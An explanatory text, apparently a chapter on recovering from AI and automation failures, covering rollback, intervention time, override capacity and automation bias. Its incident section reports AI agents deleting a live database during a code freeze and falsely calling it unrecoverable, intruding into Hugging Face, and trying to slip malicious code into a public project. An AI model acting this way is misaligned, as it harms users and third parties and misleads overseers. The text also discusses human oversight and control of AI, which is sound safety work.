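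Macrae calls the remedy *failure isolators*, features that reveal a failure and keep it from spreading. His interviewees wanted each AI system to have a narrow, clearly specified function that staff could audit routinely. He also describes *disruption amplifiers*, which make a small error harder to recover from. For example, if an AI system sorts X-rays and removes the apparently normal ones, nobody looks at them again, and a patient with a missed illness may return six months later. One clinician preferred to use AI for conditions that give doctors several chances to notice a mistake. The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, before hospitals had today's language models, and they record informed people's fears but don't measure how often such failures happen.

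For the infusion controller, a simple isolator could be to install each software update on five beds first. A faulty update would then endanger five patients instead of thirty. However, improvements would roll out more slowly, and the hospital would have two versions in use at once, so it would collect fewer hours of evidence on each.

*Manual fallback* means that people can do the work themselves. Its main cost is staff, which hospitals often buy automation to save on. Suppose the thirty-bed unit employs ten nurses per shift because the controller makes the adjustments, and each nurse can safely adjust two pumps by hand. A nurse can easily cope if one controller fails, but if all thirty fail at once, the nurses can look after only twenty patients, and the other ten have no one to adjust their pumps. The hospital must either pay for five more nurses on every shift or have a way to summon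 them quickly. It also has to give the nurses enough practice to keep up their skill.

*Spare capacity* works well against faults that occur independently. If each of the thirty pumps has a 1% chance of breaking on a given day, two spare pumps are enough on all but about one day in 300. But an update that disables every pump would also disable any spares that run the same software.

*Rollback* means returning software or data to an earlier saved state. A company that wants this option must store copies where the failing system can't delete them, and practise restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete. Rollback also loses whatever was recorded after the copy was made. The documentation of Replit, which sells an AI programming tool, says that a rollback discards all later changes, including the user's own edits, according to the technology news site The Stack. And rollback changes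 only the records, so returning the infusion controller's log to noon doesn't remove the drug that the pump delivered to the patient at one o'clock.

### Three incidents with AI agents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data, as the software writer Vanlightly recounts. According to SFist (2025), Replit confirmed that a backup had restored the database, and began to separate the databases developers experiment on from the ones customers use.

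Two larger incidents followed in July 2026. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing intruded into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, the digital keys that the company's services use. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the platform, but at the time of publication it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

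Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and the human maintainer refused it. AISI has found no real-world harm as a result.

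| | Replit database | Hugging Face | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | July 2025 | 11–13 July 2026 | 25–28 July 2026 |
| Detection | by the user, by 18 July | by Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | by AISI's security team, on 28 July |
| Containment | too late, as the deletion was complete | by 16 July | within an hour of the alert |
| What people restored | the database, from a backup | compromised machines (rebuilt) and credentials (replaced) | public web pages, by removing what the agents had left there |
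| What nobody could restore | any work newer than the backup | the secrecy of the data accessed | messages that people had already received |

The dates for the Hugging Face intrusion come from a Reuters report summarised in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. Reuters also reported that OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack with its own agents. OpenAI replied that the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. In its public disclosure, OpenAI said its security team had found the unusual activity internally but gave no date, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

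OpenAI could have started its recovery much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which covers the same findings, adds that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. AISI had a similar delay on a smaller scale. Its staff shut everything down in less than an hour, but the agents had been active for up to three days by then because nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI is therefore now introducing real-time monitoring.

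In the AISI case, stopping one agent did not contain its effects either, because agents in other runs found and reused accounts and instructions it had left on a public website. AISI had to work with GitHub, the site's owner, to remove the material and notify the users concerned. The known extent of the Hugging Face incident also grew after the first reports. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services.

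Lemkin nearly lost recoverable data because his only information was the agent's incorrect report that recovery was impossible. People who plan a recovery need a source of information that doesn't depend on the system that failed. At Hugging Face, staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines and finished in hours what they estimate would usually take days. They advise others to have such a model ready before an incident.

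All three recoveries went fairly well, partly because most of the damage was to data and machines that people could copy, rebuild or replace. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A recovery rate of three out of three would be misleading, because the public hears only about incidents that somebody detected.

### Reversibility in the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU considers reversibility when deciding which uses of AI count as high-risk. Annex III lists such uses, including some in education, employment and the courts. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain that the European Commission may add a use to the list only if it assesses the risk and finds it at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

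Article 7(2) sets out eleven criteria for this assessment. One is how easily people can correct or reverse an AI system's outcome, given the technical means available. The harder the outcome is to reverse, the stronger the case for adding the use to the list. Other criteria include how autonomously the system acts, whether a human can override it, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect.

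The Act restricts this criterion in favour of the people at risk by never counting outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. A company could not argue, for instance, that its system's wrong diagnoses are harmless because patients usually recover. On a literal reading, the criterion can then do little to keep a use off the list, since the Commission assesses a use because it suspects a risk to health, safety or rights. The criterion can still help where people correct an output before it affects anyone.

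Another criterion is whether existing EU law already provides effective redress, but the Act excludes claims for damages. The Commission therefore does not consider a use less risky because people could sue for money, and the Act treats a harm that money can compensate but not undo much like any other irreversible harm.

Neither Article 7(2) nor the Commission's guidance so far gives a formula for combining the criteria. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies severity should come first, and they warn of "risk hacking" if companies can choose their own calculation methods. The danger is greatest under Article 6(3), which lets a company exempt its own system from a listed category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. A company that overestimates how well its staff can reverse mistakes could exempt a system that belongs on the list.

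The infusion controller's classification would not depend on any of this. The Act has a separate route for products that EU safety law already covers, and that route makes a medical device high-risk if it needs approval from an outside body, however quickly a nurse can correct it.

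## Whether there is time to intervene

If the illustrative infusion controller gives an overdose, the nurse can prevent a stroke only by turning the pump down soon enough. The same condition applies to any recovery:

time needed < time available

*Time available* is the interval between a fault and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. *Time needed* is the interval between the fault and an effective response. It has five parts:

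- *noticing* that something is wrong;
- *diagnosing* the cause, at least well enough to choose a response;
- *deciding* what to do;
- *acting*;
- *waiting* for the action to work.

Suppose the controller's sensor drifts, the pump starts to run too fast, and the patient is likely to have a stroke after 12 minutes at this rate. The drug takes about 2 minutes to wear off, so the time available to correct the pump is 10 minutes. The hospital has already subtracted those 2 minutes, so it shouldn't count them again in the time needed. The nurse typically takes 2 minutes to notice the problem, 3 to diagnose it and decide what to do, and 1 to act. The time needed is therefore 6 minutes, which leaves 4 to spare.

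Engineers in the process industries call the time available the *process safety time*, but they sometimes disagree about when it ends. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, draws on one part of the standard IEC 61508 and ends it at the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes another part of the standard, which ends it when the protective action has to be complete. For the controller, these times would be 12 minutes and 10 minutes, so a hospital that planned with the longer figure would wrongly think that a correction at minute 11 was in time.

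Carmakers use the term *fault-tolerant time interval* for the time within which a car must detect a fault and reach a safe state (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the term for networked devices and defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible failure. Using the minimum is prudent for the hospital too, because some patients will have a stroke sooner than others and nobody knows in advance which.

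A protective system seldom has the whole interval to act. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the oil refinery trade magazine PTQ, counts only the time left after the process reaches the point that triggers the system. If the controller's alarm sounds when the drug rate passes a limit, the minutes the rate takes to reach that limit are already lost. An alarm on the pressure reading might never sound, because it would depend on the drifting sensor.

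### How often the nurse is too late

Six minutes is only a typical response. Suppose drills show that half of all responses take longer than 6 minutes and 5% take longer than 10. Response times are usually lopsided, because nobody can respond in less than no time but a few people take very long. A common way to describe them is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Its spread, σ, follows from the two figures:

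σ = ln(10/6) / 1.645 = 0.311

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve beyond which 5% of cases lie. Now suppose the alarm sounds 2 minutes late. A nurse who would have needed more than 8 minutes will now miss the 10-minute limit, and 8 minutes lies

ln(8/6) / 0.311 = 0.93

standard deviations above the middle. About 18% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 18% of responses now come too late. The same calculation gives the effect of other changes:

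| Time available | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 18% |
| 10 minutes | 5% |
| 12 minutes | 1.3% |
| 15 minutes | 0.2% |

The mean response time is a poor guide to how many responses come too late. In this example it is 6.3 minutes, well under the 10-minute limit. Suppose nurses at a second hospital are faster but less consistent, with a median response time of 5 minutes and a 95th percentile of 11.4. Their mean is lower, at 5.7 minutes, but about 8% of their responses come too late.

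The slowest responses are also the hardest to measure. In 100 drills at the first hospital, only about five responses would take longer than 10 minutes, and the drills may not include a night when the nurse is busy with another patient. The lognormal curve also assumes that somebody eventually responds.

### Measured times for drivers

Researchers have often measured how long drivers take to respond when a car's automation reaches its limits and they have to take over. *Takeover time* usually runs from the car's request, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

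Much of this range reflects the situation. In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Drivers who were given more time took 1.35 seconds longer on average, because they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A slow takeover therefore doesn't always mean that the driver couldn't have taken over faster.

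Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 miles an hour, the car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more. Stanton wants designers to allow for the full range of drivers instead of the mean or median.

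Zhang and colleagues agree that the risk of a collision depends on the slowest responses. They warn that their averages leave out drivers who never responded, and that most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, which probably sped up their responses. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency and respond more slowly than on a road. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe amount of time.

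A driver's first action also doesn't end the danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum *time to collision*, the time until the two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed, was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A test that stops timing when the driver first brakes leaves out the rest of the time needed to intervene.

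### Estimates for nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers have long used *time-reliability curves* to estimate the chance that a control room crew will respond too late. These curves give the probability that a crew has not yet responded after a given time. Hannaman and colleagues developed a well-known version in 1984 from simulator data. Analysts estimate the crew's median response time, adjust it for experience, stress and the quality of the controls, and compare it with the time available.

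In one worked example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew has to do it by hand within 79 seconds. The median response is 25 seconds, which the analysts raise by 28% for stress, to 32 seconds. For a well-practised response, the formula is

P(no response by time t) = exp(−[(t/m − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2)

where m is the median. With t = 79 and m = 32, the probability is 0.0029, or about 3 in 1,000.

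Critics object that the result is very sensitive to the estimated median. If the median were 40 seconds instead of 32, the probability of failure would be about 2%, nearly seven times as high. Analysts must also decide whether a response requires using a practised skill, applying a rule or working out something new. Each type has its own curve, and choosing the wrong one can change the result by up to a factor of 100. The method also uses the same curves for crews that never notice a problem and crews that respond too slowly, although these failures have different causes.

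For a complex system, the curves' most serious omission is misdiagnosis. They measure only whether a crew responded, so a crew that quickly does the wrong thing counts as a success. A later version of the method, which uses the lognormal distribution as in the infusion example, has the same problem. The curves are most useful for comparing arrangements, such as an alarm now with an alarm two minutes later, and least reliable as a source of exact probabilities.

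The handover can also go wrong. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that the essential condition for high automation in nuclear plants is an acceptable risk when control passes between human and machine. One hazard they list is a system that requests human intervention only when the process has already reached a critical phase. They also cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant, where staff did not finish switching a control rod from automatic to manual control. The reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

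### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at steep angles. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down for almost ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but MCAS would start again five seconds after they released the switches.

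Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would quickly notice, pull back on the column and use the switches to *trim* the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser until the column no longer needs force. If the stabiliser kept moving, the engineers expected pilots to follow a memorised procedure and cut power to its motor. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

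The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in 2019 that Boeing's tests had made the problem look easier than it was because they reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also made a control column shake to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude. The crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered while flying close to the ground. The Lion Air crew, in the first crash, had never read about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

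On Lion Air Flight 610, the captain counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

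After the first crash, Boeing reminded airlines of this procedure. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the crew cut the power about half a minute after MCAS first activated, but by then this was not enough to save the aircraft. It was already badly out of trim and flying very fast, and they could not turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

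Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong, and that they had helped make reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated MCAS commands. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a part but argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered if they had managed their speed and followed the procedures. Even if the NTSB is right, a design that needs a crew to do everything correctly in under a minute has little margin for variation between crews.

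Before the US regulator allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the design as well as the training. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column. These design changes make a slow response by pilots much less dangerous.

### When a fault outruns diagnosis

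Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, suggest four indicators of whether people can intervene in time when an AI component fails:

- *time delay*: how long the component's output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude;
- *observability*: how well people can see the relevant state of the system, from 0 to 5;
- *human attention*: how many hours a day somebody monitors it, or how long passes between checks;
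- *correctability*: how easily people can correct a failure once they have found it, from 0 to 5.

For the infusion controller, the time delay is minutes, and correctability is fairly high because the nurse can set the pump by hand. The scores depend on judgement and don't combine into a probability, but they help identify systems where one indicator is enough to rule out a rescue. Williams and Yampolskiy give automated stock trading as an example of a system that can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before its operators realise anything is wrong.

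On 1 August 2012, the automated trading system at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, malfunctioned. Technicians had installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a program the firm no longer used. Certain new orders activated this program, which kept buying and selling shares because it no longer registered when an order was complete. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

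The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading started, staff misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old program on those servers as well and increased the losses.

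Stopping all trading would have required no diagnosis, but according to the SEC, Knight had no adequate procedures for responding to such an incident. It had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not connected the limit to any automatic control. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic stop could have acted almost at once, but no person could have noticed the problem, diagnosed it and decided what to do in a second.

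### When there is too much to review

Time can also run out when each individual output is slow enough to check but there are too many of them. Suppose a company's AI system produces 600 outputs an hour, such as decisions on insurance claims, and a person needs 3 minutes to review each. An hour's output then requires

600 × 3 minutes = 1,800 minutes = 30 hours of review

The company needs 30 full-time reviewers working without pause. If the system runs day and night, the company needs 90 people on three eight-hour shifts, plus cover for breaks, weekends and illness.

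If the company employs only 20 reviewers, they check 400 outputs an hour and the backlog grows by 200 an hour. After eight hours, 1,600 outputs are waiting, and a new one waits four hours for review. If each decision takes effect after an hour, nearly every check comes too late from the third hour onwards. The reviewers could keep up by spending 2 minutes on each output instead of 3, but they would miss more errors.

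The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, an opinion article first published in the Financial Times, describes the same difficulty in war. Military AI can greatly increase the number of potential targets and cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds. A person may still approve every attack, but the article questions how much control that person really has.

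The number of simultaneous errors also matters at the bedside. Suppose a faulty update makes three infusion controllers overdose their patients at the same time, and one nurse is responsible for all three. The nurse notices after 2 minutes and takes 4 minutes to correct each controller. The corrections come at minutes 6, 10 and 14, so the second is right at the limit and the third is too late. If the nurse realises after the first patient that the others have the same problem, the other two corrections take only a minute each and all three come in time. A message that several controllers have raised their rates together could therefore save more time than a faster pump.

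### Ways to gain time

Designers can sometimes add a delay before an irreversible step. For example, the company whose agent paid its suppliers twice could have held every payment until the next morning. A delay helps only if somebody uses it to look for mistakes, and it is unsuitable for urgent actions, such as the infusion controller raising a dose when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

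*Slower operation* is a milder version. If engineers limit how quickly the controller can raise the rate, an overdose takes longer to become dangerous. Extending the time available from 10 to 15 minutes would reduce late responses from 5% to 0.2%. But a patient who suddenly needs much more of the drug would also get it later. The hospital would have to compare the injuries the limit prevents with those it causes, and might set a looser limit for patients whose blood pressure tends to fall suddenly.

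An earlier alarm also gives people more time, but it can come too early. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automation and concluded that no fixed amount of time suits all drivers and situations. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. Drivers given too little time react hastily, but they may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. The proposal still needs testing, and it will work only as well as the car predicts the time the slowest drivers need. Similarly, a more sensitive infusion alarm warns the nurse sooner but sounds more often when nothing is wrong.

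Automatic stops don't depend on how fast people react. In the experiment described in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulated car asked its driver to take over and came to a standstill after 30 seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that some researchers would have the car stop without asking the driver when drivers can hardly regain stable control. Automatic stops require a place where it is safe to stand still and a detector that works faster than the fault develops. A detector that is too sensitive will stop the system needlessly.

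The infusion controller could switch automatically to its fallback, the doctor's preset rate, if nobody answers the alarm within 4 minutes. An unanswered alarm at minute 2 would then lead to a switch at minute 6, which is 4 minutes before the limit.

When there are too many actions to review, people can review a selection of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy AI should have in software security: an action's consequences, its reversibility, its urgency, how easily people can verify it and how exposed it is to attackers. The insurer could similarly review only large or irreversible decisions. If it selected 60 of the 600 outputs each hour, three reviewers could check them.

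The benefit of review depends on how well the company selects which outputs to review. Suppose 6 of the 600 outputs each hour are harmful and the reviewers recognise every harmful output they see. A random selection of 60 would include fewer than one of the six on average. A selection that included five would still let one through every hour, or 24 a day. If that is too many, the company needs better selection, more reviewers or fewer outputs.

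Actions that are both urgent and irreversible are the hardest to make safe, because delaying them defeats their purpose and reviewing them later can't undo them. For these actions, the company needs either a guard that can block harmful ones immediately or strong evidence that harmful ones are rare enough to accept.

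## Whether people can override the system, and should

Having enough time does not help a nurse whose manual control doesn't work. Suppose the illustrative infusion controller's pump has a dial for setting the rate by hand, but the software overwrites the nurse's setting after every pressure reading. The nurse could not change the dose for more than a few seconds, yet an inspector who checked only that the pump has a dial would still tick it off a list. That check would miss the pump's lack of *override capacity*, which is how well a person can override a system and get the result they intended.

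*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such a control a "pseudo-option", and gives the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the supervisor's actions by default. A hospital can find a broken button by pressing it in a drill, but might take much longer to notice that doctors keep switching the controller back on after nurses switch it off.

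### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively if, and only if, four conditions hold:

- *causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
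- *self-control*: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

The nurse has causal power if the dial changes the flow of the drug and the change lasts. An off switch would not be enough, because the patient depends on the drug. The nurse must be able to replace the controller's rate with a better one.

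Epistemic access is harder to secure. On the screen, a drifting sensor looks the same as a patient who needs more of the drug, so the nurse needs a second measurement and a rough idea of the right rate for this patient. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, so a nurse who knows that the doctor's preset rate is safer knows enough, even without knowing why the current rate is wrong.

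Self-control has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. A nurse falling asleep at the end of a night shift lacks it, and so does anyone whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders. Someone who hits a stop button by reflex can still have it, because the action follows from their decision, however quickly they made it.

Nearly every nurse wants to protect patients, but a hospital can weaken that intention by requiring a written report on every override. A nurse who only suspects a problem may then let the controller keep running. Sterz and colleagues warn of this effect, but they also expect people who have to answer for their actions to pay closer attention.

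All four conditions have to hold at the same moment. If each held on 95% of occasions, independently of the others, the nurse would meet all four on only

0.95⁴ = 81%

of occasions. In practice they are not independent, since exhaustion affects a person's attention and judgement together. Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by analysing the concept of oversight, so a hospital would have to run drills to find out how often its own nurses meet them.

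They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, a hospital that puts a nurse in charge of a dial that doesn't work cannot fairly blame the nurse for an overdose.

### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish between control and oversight, which people often treat as synonyms. *Control* consists of operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures. *Oversight* either takes place afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and its purpose is to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. An upper limit on the infusion rate is control, while a monthly review of the controller's log is oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. For example, a nurse who watches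 the screen is doing what they call active oversight, but to prevent a stroke the nurse has to turn the dial, which is control.

Manheim and Homewood mention real infusion pumps as devices that combine fixed limits on dose and flow with continuous human monitoring. They note that mistakes, miscommunication and *alert fatigue*, the habit of ignoring alarms that sound too often, can still lead to failures. They are more critical of arrangements in which a person only approves what a computer has already decided, which gives an automated process the appearance of human judgement.

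They therefore want developers to argue, for each risk, that the supervision is good enough, instead of just stating that a human is "in the loop". The argument should set out what the supervision depends on, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. They illustrate the need for reviews with a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, but whose owner starts using it to transport children. Similarly, a hospital might approve the infusion controller for a unit with one nurse for every three beds, then later move it to a ward with one for every ten.

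An override can also be partial. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions that temporarily change a system's behaviour without shutting it down. A driver could pause automatic parking while small children walk past, steer by hand around a tree, or tell the car to keep a greater distance from obstacles this time. This approach suits the infusion controller, which has no obvious safe state. A nurse could tell it to hold a lower pressure for the next half hour.

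Herrmann wants every intervention to end by itself, so that nobody can forget to switch the automation back on. That would be dangerous if a nurse had taken over because a sensor was drifting, since the controller would resume with the same wrong readings. It would be safer for the controller to stay off after a suspected fault until someone has checked it.

### Why the capacity decays

An override that works on the day of installation may not work five years later, even if the equipment has not deteriorated. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that could not be automated. Those parts are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails, and people get worse at both when they rarely have to act.

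Making the infusion controller more reliable can leave nurses with very little practice at handling its faults. A nurse who works 1,600 hours a year and looks after three beds supervises 4,800 hours of infusion a year. If the controller has one dangerous fault per 10,000 hours, the nurse will see one about every two years. If engineers improve it to the hospital's target of one per 100,000 hours, the nurse will see one about every 21 years, and many nurses will change jobs before they see any. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

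Recent evidence suggests that even experts can lose skill quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

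Inattention is a separate problem. Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Automation can also hide the signs they are watching for. If an infusion patient starts to bleed slowly, the controller raises the dose to compensate, and the blood pressure on the screen stays normal. The nurse may notice nothing until the drug can no longer hold the pressure up, and by then the bleed is severe. A display of the dose over the past few hours would show the problem much sooner.

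Automation bias affects people even when they are paying attention. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor accurate instruments in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out events but missed a few. Those students noticed 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events.

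Experience only partly protects people from accepting a system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
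| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Language models have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73%, while the doctors with error-free advice averaged 85%. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. The experiments on overreliance showed that explanations do not reliably prevent this either.

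Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people did catch a machine's errors. They also point out that people sometimes trust a system too little and override it when it is right. A nurse who has heard many false alarms may ignore the alarm and also distrust the machine's dose.

### Therac-25 and Air France 447

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two safeguards on the Therac-25 radiation machine that depended on its operators. One required operators, in the original design, to enter the settings beside the patient and then again at a console outside the room, so that the computer could compare the two entries. Operators complained that this took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy each setting by pressing the return key. The second entry was meant to catch typing errors, but operators could now press the key in rapid succession and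 confirm the settings without reading them.

The machine also paused when it detected certain problems, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the letter P. Pauses were frequent and seldom seemed to matter, so pressing P became routine. In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused and its display showed that it had given no dose. The operator pressed P, got the same result, and pressed it three more times. The patient had received a massive overdose. The operator could have stopped the treatment, but the false display was a reason to continue, and the staff had learned to ignore the pauses.

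On Air France Flight 447, the pilots had to take over with almost no warning. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot could not work without reliable speeds and switched itself off. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and *stalled*, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

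French investigators reported in 2012 that the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 were wrong for less than a minute. The controls worked throughout, and in the early stages the pilots could have recovered by lowering the nose, but they never realised that the plane had stalled. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall alarm sounded for 54 seconds without a break, but it made things worse by falling silent at very low speeds, when the computer rejected the sensor data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose for a moment, the data became valid and the alarm started again.

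Airlines and hospitals can slow this decay, but each method has a drawback. Nurses could set the infusion rate by hand on one shift a month, although the patients' blood pressure would probably be less steady on those shifts. Instructors could introduce faults in a training room, since people who see a system's errors in training get better at spotting them. But, as Bainbridge pointed out, instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. Nurses could also write down the rate they would choose before looking at the controller's. Sterz and colleagues report that forming a judgement first seems to reduce the influence of a machine's answer, but that people dislike systems that make them do it.

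### Who should have the last word?

A nurse who can override a controller can also do so when the controller is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. These experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, so they don't settle who should decide in a rare emergency.

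In *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, Maggetti (2026) approaches the question through two Soviet emergencies. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, and radar showed nothing. He went against procedure and classified the alert as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

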